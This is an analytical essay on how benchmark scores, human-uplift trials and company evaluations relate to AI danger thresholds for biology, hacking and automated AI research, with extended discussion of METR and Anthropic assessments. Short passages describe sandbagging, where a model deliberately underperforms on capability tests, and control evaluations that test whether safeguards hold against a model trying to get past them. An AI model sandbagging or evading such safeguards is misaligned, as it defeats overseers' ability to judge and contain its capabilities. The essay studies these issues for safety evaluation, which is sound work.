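On this curve, doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by about 2 percentage points. Models therefore need to improve by only about 2 points to handle tasks twice as long at the old success rate, and they did so every 2.7 months. This impressive doubling time represents the same progress as a modest gain of 8 to 10 points a year.

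| | Software-style curve (*β* = 0.6) | Workplace curve (*β* = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon doubling time | 3.6 months | 2.7 months |
| Success on a given task rises from 60% to 90% | 16 months | 5 years |
| Success on a given task rises from 60% to 99% | 3 years | Almost 12 years |

The workplace horizon doubles faster, but reliability on workplace tasks improves about four times more slowly. Forecasters often compare doubling times across fields, so they can be wrong about which field will get dependable AI first.

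A percent-of-benchmark forecast would be badly wrong on these data. Frontier models went from 60% to 70% on 90-minute tasks between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. A straight line through those figures reaches 100% in mid-2029. If models followed the fitted curve instead, they would be at about 90% by then and reach 99% around 2036. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% in 2030, depending on task length, and consider even that a fast scenario because it assumes that progress doesn't slow down.

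On this evidence, AI systems can score highly many years before they reach a threshold that requires near-perfect work without human help. This applies most clearly to written work in fields where task length hardly matters. Attacks on computer systems are closer to METR's tasks, where the wait for reliability is shorter, but nobody has measured how systems approach 99% reliability even on those tasks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which have been very similar.

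A model needs much less reliability to reach thresholds based on how much it helps people. Google DeepMind's level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons depends on how much assistance a model gives, and a person can correct a flawed answer or ask again. On the workers' scale, a rating of 4 to 6 means an answer is useful after editing. The 60% success rate counts those answers as failures, so it makes this kind of threshold look further away than it is.

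## Experiments that compare scores with real work

Benchmark tasks have to be self-contained and easy to check, but much paid work is neither. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that real workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people, goals change partway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. An AI system could therefore get a full score on a benchmark and still leave much of a job undone. To measure how much, researchers have asked the people who would use AI systems' answers to grade those answers, and have run trials that compare people working with and without AI.

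### Code that passes the tests but fails the review

SWE-bench Verified counts a bug fix as correct if it passes the automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer responsible for the code also reads the fix and decides whether to merge it. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written fixes for 95 of its problems. The fixes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and METR did not tell the maintainers who wrote each fix.

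METR also showed the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that 100% means doing as well as the original human fixes. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still 24 points below the automatic scores on average, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests.

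How far a system that passes every test would fall short of the human standard depends on how one extrapolates this result. It would fall 24% short if the gap stays at 24 points, or 50% short if maintainers keep rejecting half of all passing fixes. The data don't show which assumption is right, because none of the five models was close to a full score. The gap seemed to widen by about 10 points a year, but this trend mostly disappears when METR includes only models that held the record when they came out.

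Not all of the reasons for rejection are relevant to forecasts of danger. Some fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other parts of the program, and failures like these would matter to an attacker. Others were just wordy or ignored the project's style, which doesn't affect whether an attack works. A coding score therefore overstates how close a model is to a hacking threshold by less than the full gap suggests.

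METR also gave each model only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after getting feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the remaining problems, and it does not claim to have found a basic limit on what the models can do.

Some of the benchmark's tests have the opposite flaw and reject valid fixes. METR found this in only one of 27 problems it checked, and correcting for it hardly changed the result. OpenAI's audit found many more cases, but it concentrated on problems that a strong model kept failing.

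The gap was wider on larger tasks. In an earlier study of 18 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers considered none of its solutions ready to merge. The human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the later study.

### Slower with AI, but feeling faster

METR's 2025 trial measured how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced open-source developers on projects they knew well. The developers submitted 246 tasks they had already planned to do, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had saved them about 20% of their time.

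The best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own, so METR and other experts had not expected a slowdown. Anyone who had used those scores to predict how much AI would help these developers would have expected a speedup, but the developers were slower with AI.

The 19% slowdown is weaker evidence about what the models could do. Developers were free to ignore the AI, so they would never have been slower with it if they had known exactly when it would help. Part of the slowdown must therefore come from developers using AI on the wrong tasks or for too long, and they can learn to do better without any improvement in the models.

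METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these results in February:

| Trial | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
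| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR calls the new data only very weak evidence of how much faster AI makes developers. Some people declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

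The resulting error can be large. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. The measured saving is 27.5% if the developer submits all ten tasks, but only 5% if they keep back the three on which AI helps most. One real participant described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

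In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) found some support for this explanation in METR's data. Tasks took 6% less time with AI overall, but 12% less when developers had predicted a substantial saving. If developers can partly tell where AI will help, it would probably have saved more time on the tasks they held back than on those they submitted. METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than its estimates. In *METR’s developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) rightly objects to quoting the 18% as a measured productivity gain.

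Forecasts of automated AI research are sensitive to estimates of how much AI currently speeds up engineers. The uplift formula that Lifland and colleagues use puts automated coding 21 months away if AI doubles engineers' speed, as Kokotajlo estimated, but 32 months away if it saves them 18% of their time.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and notes that others at METR reject his conclusion.

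### Novices in a biology laboratory

For biological risks, the largest public experiment is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether AI helps beginners do practical laboratory work that has both legitimate and dangerous uses. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

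The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Almost nobody did.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Rate the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Rate that experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |

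People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as people without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other measures looked somewhat better for AI. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the group without AI. The researchers also analyzed all the tasks together, which they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

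The laboratory participants had OpenAI's o3 and several newer models, which did very well on written tests. Götting and colleagues (2025), who built the Virology Capabilities Test, reported that o3 scored 43.8% on it, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. A forecaster who inferred from the test that every beginner now had an expert adviser would have expected a much larger effect.

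Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations. Experts write the test questions in technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But participants who used AI more were no more successful on the one task with enough data to check. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading.

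These results show that written scores overstated how much the models of mid-2025 helped beginners with practical work. The results are a poor guide to what a trained team could do with the same models. The trial was also easier in some ways than a real project, because it supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require participants to combine the tasks into a whole.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

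AI companies are a good place to look for abilities that AI still lacks. Their researchers already use AI heavily, so failures there are less likely to come from unfamiliarity with the tools. OpenAI estimated that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finish, without human help, the research tasks that staff give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

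These rates are lower than time horizons would suggest. On METR's curve, a system with a horizon of 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, should complete about 70% of three-hour tasks. Some of the difference may arise because METR measures tasks by how long they take newcomers. A newcomer might need nine hours for a task that takes an OpenAI researcher three, and the curve would then predict 54%. But OpenAI had stronger models by October, so this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

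The average also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose they delegated only monitoring, which agents complete 79% of the time, and the kind of work they complete 25% of the time. Agents would complete 47% of tasks overall if monitoring made up 40% of them, and 57% if it made up 60%, even though no agent had improved. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better choices could explain part of the rise since March. In future, if researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder tasks, the success rate may stall while ability keeps growing.

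If the rise continued in a straight line, it would reach 100% on two-to-four-hour tasks in early 2028. Even that would not mean that AI had replaced the researchers, who still choose the tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that staff interviewed by OpenAI criticised the agents' research judgment, which fits METR's weaker results on judgment tasks. The staff said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that an AI agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

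A low percentage of work led by AI can also make a threshold look too far away. Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, meaning it did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Yet METR's autumn estimate put Anthropic's pace of progress close to the doubling in the company's threshold for automated research, and AI probably caused most of the speedup. Anthropic may therefore have been near that threshold when AI led only about a quarter of the work.

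METR had no control group for this estimate. It also measured progress on clearly defined tasks, so the estimate may not apply to less structured research. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Missing ability or slow adoption?

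People who trust benchmarks more than trials reply that trials are always out of date. The biology trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out six months later. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons have doubled about four times since the trial ended. The maintainers reviewed first attempts from models that are now more than a year old. Participants in the biology trial also had four hours of training in using AI, and anyone planning a serious attack could practise for far longer.

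The reply is strongest where the gap comes from users. To separate slow adoption from missing ability, one can imagine AI developers releasing nothing new for two years. Only a gap caused by inexperience would shrink, as people learned to use the existing models.

By this test, the developer slowdown is mainly evidence of slow adoption. The fixes that maintainers rejected because they didn't work are evidence that scores overstate ability, at least for a system that gets one attempt. OpenAI's figures also suggest this, but less precisely, because the tasks were not a fixed set. The biology trial shows both effects, since beginners could learn to ask better questions, but models also often gave them wrong technical details, and practice would only partly make up for that.

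Slow adoption is a weaker reason to push back a forecast of danger than to push back a forecast of economic change. A company's productivity depends on most of its staff, but a threshold for misuse may depend on the few people who are best at using AI. A trial of typical users can easily miss them. For thresholds based on what a model can do without human help, users' habits hardly matter.

Thresholds based on how much a model helps people with few skills are different, because the user's difficulties limit the danger. If beginners can't get useful answers out of a model, it doesn't yet help them much, however high it scores. This protection can weaken quickly, since a better interface or a short guide might be enough for them to get useful answers.

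### Predicting uplift from scores

Repeating a trial for every new model would be too slow. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose using past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, which they define as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. A statistical model would estimate a weight for each benchmark:

predicted uplift = constant + weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + …

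Developers could then enter a new model's scores to predict its uplift, and run a human trial only as a spot check or when the prediction passed a set limit. The proposal addresses the main fault of the percent-of-benchmark forecast, the assumption that danger begins at 100%, because the trials would show how much uplift went with each score.

There is very little data for testing whether benchmark scores predict uplift on harmful tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of such tasks, but only five report an uplift ratio. Those five give nine ratios across several tasks, and no study gives more than three for a single task. A formula with two benchmarks and a constant would fit three ratios perfectly even if the benchmarks had nothing to do with the danger.

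The ratios are also noisy. In two Anthropic studies of people drafting plans for acquiring biological weapons, the uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 2.1 in the first and 1.5 in the second, and the newer Claude Opus 4 gave an uplift of 2.5 in the second. Participants in the biology trial could also use Claude Opus 4, without a clear benefit, so uplift on written plans doesn't necessarily predict uplift in a laboratory.

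The number of people a trial needs depends on the smallest effect it must detect. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern, and give a fivefold uplift as an example. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in the biology trial, a standard calculation shows that detecting a fivefold uplift requires about 50 people per group, while detecting a doubling requires more than 500. The biology trial was large enough to detect a fivefold uplift, and its upper limit of 2.62 is good evidence against an uplift that large for beginners using mid-2025 models.

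Tests on a computer are cheaper than tests of practical work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 10 people from non-scientific backgrounds for written questions and 47 with scientific training for programming tasks. Its tasks came from benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Studies like this can measure how much AI improves people's test results, but researchers still have to establish how those results relate to practical work. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest requiring stand-in tasks to explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks. A task that only just met this standard would leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained.

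Benchmark saturation would limit even a formula fitted to plenty of trial data. If trials found an uplift of 1.3 for models that score 40% on a benchmark and 2.0 for models that score 80%, a straight line through those points would reach 2.35 at 100%. The formula could then never predict a fivefold uplift, however strong later models became. Researchers would need harder benchmarks, or a scale without a ceiling such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and new trials whenever models moved beyond the range already tested. They would also have to repeat some trials with the same models and more practised users, because uplift can rise while every benchmark score stays the same.

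## How developers have judged whether a threshold was crossed

A company about to release a model can't wait months for a trial with human participants, so it judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold mostly from tests it can run in days or weeks. For years, developers usually argued that a model must be safe because it failed tests that any dangerous model would pass. According to Lawrence Chan of METR, quoted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, companies implicitly relied on low scores to justify releases. Models have since started passing these tests in one field after another, so developers have had to find other grounds for their decisions.

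### What a low score can rule out

A rule-out evaluation tests for an ability that the dangerous capability requires. Suppose a model can't guide a beginner through making a weapon unless it can spot errors in laboratory instructions. Failing to spot them would rule out the capability. A high score would show only that this test can no longer rule it out, because the model may still be useless at every other stage of the work.

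Failing a test can be stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability than passing is that the model has it. In an invented example, an evaluator thinks before testing a new model that there is a 30% chance it has some dangerous capability. A model with the capability would pass the test 95% of the time, and a model without it would pass half the time.

| | Chance of the capability after a fail | Chance of the capability after a pass |
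|---|---|---|
| The test works as designed | 4% | 45% |
| Poor testing, so capable models pass only 70% of the time | 20% | 38% |
| Nearly saturated, so models without the capability pass 90% of the time | 18% | 31% |

When the test works, failing it almost rules out that a model has crossed the threshold, but passing it leaves the evaluator unsure. Once almost every model passes, another pass changes the estimate by only one point.

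The second row shows what happens when a low score is misleading. Testers may fail to draw out a model's full ability, a problem known as weak elicitation. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to it. If this had been a dangerous-capability test with a threshold of 90%, testers using the standard set-up would have cleared a model that could complete every task. Models that refuse dangerous requests also score badly, so testers need a version without the usual safety training.

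A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Stelling and colleagues list this as one reason AI is harder to manage than older hazardous industries. Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 for sandbagging by having another model grade transcripts of its behaviour and a researcher read the suspicious ones. The company found no explicit case but conceded that it could easily have missed a subtle one.

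Finally, the tested ability may not be necessary. A model doesn't need to be able to write malicious software if the attacker can buy it.

### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without a finding

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against theft of the model and its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that any of its earlier models had crossed the threshold for such weapons. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, so it applied the protections without having concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

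The evidence was ambiguous. Claude Opus 4 improved people's written plans for acquiring biological weapons, but AI gave beginners no clear help in the laboratory trial that summer. Anthropic was right not to wait for proof, because waiting would have meant releasing the model with weaker protections while the question stayed open, and a mistake could have been very harmful.

Scores on written tests had risen well before this. Transformer reports that Lab-Bench, a test of practical biology knowledge, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the test's questions about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. Anthropic continued to rule out the dangerous capability in its own models for another eight months, although a forecaster who took the expert score as the threshold would have expected danger almost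 at once.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released on September 1, reports the company's judgment that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, a level it calls CB-1. By the company's own judgments, the benchmark percentage ran ahead of the threshold by at least eight months and perhaps as much as two years. Nobody knows when models crossed the threshold, because the tests could show only when there was no longer enough evidence of safety.

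### When the tests for AI research ran out

The same thing happened with AI research, where developers had less other evidence to rely on. Anthropic's tests were already close to saturation with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In a thread quoted by the forum user Wunan, Hjalmar Wijk of METR warned that the company had offered very little evidence against an imminent and dramatic acceleration of AI research. The model's heaviest users at Anthropic estimated a median twofold speed-up in their own work, though Wijk suspected they were exaggerating.

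In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Its tests had ruled this out for earlier models but could not do so for Claude Opus 4.6, which saturated them, so the company asked 16 employees, who said the model did not meet the threshold.

If those 16 were a random sample, a unanimous no would imply, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 17% of their colleagues disagreed. But a survey can't protect against an error everyone shares. The respondents also worked for the company whose product they were judging.

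METR (2026) reviewed the company's case in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and pointed to its own research on how badly people judge their productivity with AI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that some of the other evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, was not public.

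METR's more important objection was that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before it fully automated anyone's job. Later events supported this objection. In July, Anthropic changed its threshold to include a doubling in the pace of progress. In September it still considered its best model "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers", but in November it determined that it had met the new threshold. A test of whether AI can replace a junior researcher would have missed the danger that came first.

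Anyone who took full marks on the entry-level tests to mean that automated research had arrived would have been about nine months early, judging by Anthropic's determination in November. The comparison is loose because the threshold changed during those months, and the real error may be smaller if Anthropic was slow to recognise that the threshold had been crossed.

### Why harder tests are scarce

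The obvious remedy is to write tests that current models fail, but this takes a lot of skilled work. Timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, not counting the time needed to design the tasks and check the answers.

The tests also go out of date quickly. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours, so it should fail most 32-hour tasks. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the best models will succeed at half of such tasks about five months later. A test suite that takes half a year to build could therefore lose most of its ability to rule out a capability before it is first used. The title of a November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues describes AI research abilities as "getting harder to measure".

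Developers can also change the argument they make for a model's safety. Stelling and colleagues distinguish inability arguments (the model lacks a capability), control arguments (safeguards would prevent harm even if the model has the capability), and alignment arguments (the model is unlikely to attempt harm). Buck Shlegeris, who works on tests of control, predicted in the Transformer article that inability arguments would fail within a year.

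Control tests measure how often people playing the part of a model get past its safeguards, something a capability benchmark can't show. A company that relies on these tests to argue that its model is safe no longer needs to know exactly when the model crosses the threshold, but the safeguards must work by then. Transformer quotes Chan as saying the field was "not at all" ready for the change.

### Biology and hacking in late 2026

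A model crosses Anthropic's next biological threshold, CB-2, if it can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. In September the company judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

The November decision drew on an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult research problems, including one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage exercise said they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model.

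Sixteen hours is two working days, so if the graders were right, the model made the teams roughly seven times as fast. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very useful for reviewing literature and analysing data, but that it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. A weapons programme would need a rare expert to judge novelty and pick out the details that matter, so the feasibility score is the better guide to CB-2, and the decision looks reasonable.

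A feasibility score of 3 out of 10 does not mean a model is 30% of the way to the threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that nobody outside the company knows what higher score would have triggered the threshold. Without that number, outsiders can see from the scores that models are improving, but not how much further they have to go.

Anthropic did not use a threshold for hacking. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a comparison of the companies' policies, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic first left the exact threshold undecided, then dropped cyberattacks as a category in February 2026. It still introduced safeguards because, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model released in June could cause serious damage without them. A weaker model answers certain requests instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions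 on average. When Claude Fable 5.1 proved better at hacking, Anthropic widened the safety margin.

In this case, Anthropic decided when to begin safeguards without relying on a percentage or a formal threshold. This was a sensible response to stronger models, but outsiders have no stated standard for checking its next decision.

Anterola and colleagues find that OpenAI's High cyber threshold and Google DeepMind's single cyber threshold describe roughly the same harm. But OpenAI defines its threshold by what a model can do, while Google's depends on how much expected harm the model adds, so a model can meet OpenAI's without meeting Google's. A hacking test can provide fairly direct evidence that a model has crossed OpenAI's threshold, but judging Google's also requires estimating how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do.

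### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Anthropic's revised threshold for AI research refers to a doubling in the rate of progress, which gave outsiders something closer to a measurable quantity. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the baseline is the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Acceleration from faster growth in computing power doesn't count.

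METR's investigation of Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included around 15 interviews. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. The team saw benchmark results for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the team did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

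The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

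Factors of 1.6 and 2 both lie well inside the 95% interval, so the public data support a substantial acceleration much better than they support a doubling. METR's conclusion that the pace had roughly doubled also draws on evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR says the company wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose when redactions affected its findings, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. It also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

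It is also uncertain how much of the acceleration counts toward the threshold. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, but the 80% share it attributes to AI is only a guess. If all of the acceleration counts once AI is its main cause, overall progress only has to double. If AI has to double the pace by itself, overall progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast, because AI's 80% share of the extra 1.25 is 1. Anthropic's wording, as Cotra reports it, fits the first reading better.

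### The same threshold in public and in private

Anthropic's statements show how much a company's wording matters when an estimate is this close to the threshold. Its public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. In that version, Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

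A difference of 0.03 is meaningless for an estimate this uncertain, but it put the company on the safe side of its own threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that later estimates from the index rose from at least 1.5 in one Anthropic system card to about 1.7 in another, and then to METR's 1.9. The last increase came from adding recent internal models. Someone who could see only released models could have concluded that a single model had jumped ahead and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

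The September system card had offered a different reassurance, that Claude Mythos 5.1's effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends. That reassurance is weak because the trend itself may have doubled. Anthropic still did not apply the threshold when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, four days after METR's report, and Mowshowitz objected strongly. Cotra had already concluded from METR's findings that the company had crossed the threshold. Anthropic made its own determination later that month.

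On this evidence, the pace of the index was a better guide than any percentage. Models got full marks on the entry-level tests months before the change, while the low share of research led by AI made the threshold look too far away. The index showed the change at about the right time, but only to people who could see the scores of unreleased models.

Cotra also explains why a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. AI progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If each normally supplies half of that progress, and AI does not increase the contribution from computing power, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

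Better methods in turn require both researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in researchers' work)

A two- to threefold speed-up in methods then requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12-fold.

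The match is limited evidence, since people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. The result also depends heavily on the square root, which is an exponent of 0.5. If researchers' work mattered more than experiments and the exponent were 0.7, researchers would need to be only about three to five times as fast. With either exponent, AI could have this effect on progress without being able to replace any researcher.

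### Safeguards tied to a number

These disputes make a fixed numerical trigger attractive, because it leaves a company less room to decide, after seeing the results, that a model has not crossed the threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition.

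The simplest example comes from Magic, a start-up that develops AI for programming. In 2024 it promised to introduce full tests for dangerous capabilities if one of its models scored more than 50% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming contest problems. Anyone could run the benchmark and check whether the company had kept its promise.

A trigger set at 50% on LiveCodeBench would not work as a measure of danger, because solving contest problems has little to do with making a biological weapon and nothing special happens at 50%. LiveCodeBench also keeps adding problems, so a score depends on which months' problems the testers include. A company that wanted to avoid the trigger could choose months with harder problems or put less effort into getting good answers from the model.

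But the trigger was meant to start an investigation, so it only had to come early. DeepSeek's R1 model scored about 66% in January 2025, four months before Anthropic became the first to find that it could no longer rule out the weapons threshold for one of its own models. A company that began testing at 50% would have spent some money on tests that found nothing alarming, which is a small price for being ready, though a 50% score would be a poor reason to stop releasing models.

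Anterola and colleagues want thresholds that outsiders can compare and audit across companies. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from expected harm:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

In a hypothetical example, criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 10,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000, for a total of $20 million. If a publicly available model triples the number of attempts and doubles the success rate, the total rises to $120 million, so the model adds $100 million of harm. If the developer restricts access so that the model has only a tenth of that effect, it adds $10 million. With a threshold of $50 million in added harm, the model would cross it only if it were publicly available, even though its benchmark score is the same in both cases.

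An estimate of harm describes danger far better than a percentage does, but its inputs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues put the global cost of cybercrime at $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and describe their other values as illustrative. For biological weapons, they conclude that there is too little evidence to support any number. A company could easily choose assumptions that keep its model below the threshold, so an auditor would need to check the inputs as well as the total.

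For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a simpler rule based on the observed pace of progress, which they think could already cover the thresholds of all three leading companies. An auditor chooses a measure of AI progress, establishes its earlier trend and checks whether a new model breaks that trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index would be a suitable measure because it has no ceiling.

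The choice of baseline can still change the answer. When Anthropic analysed its own version of the index for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, it found that progress had become 1.9 times as fast if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.3 times as fast if it began with Claude Opus 4.6. The larger figure was based on about two months of progress. An auditor would have to fix the starting date and the minimum length of the new trend in advance. The auditor would also need the scores of internal models to detect an acceleration before release.

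Even then, the rule would give little warning. The index normally rises about 14 points a year, and each model's score is uncertain by about three points either way, so the difference between two scores is uncertain by about four. If the pace doubles, the extra gain takes three to four months to exceed that uncertainty. Lowering the trigger to a 50% acceleration gives less extra warning than it seems to, because the extra gain then takes about seven months to exceed the uncertainty. Scores from more models would shorten both waits, but a developer that wants its safeguards ready beforehand still has to act on a forecast.
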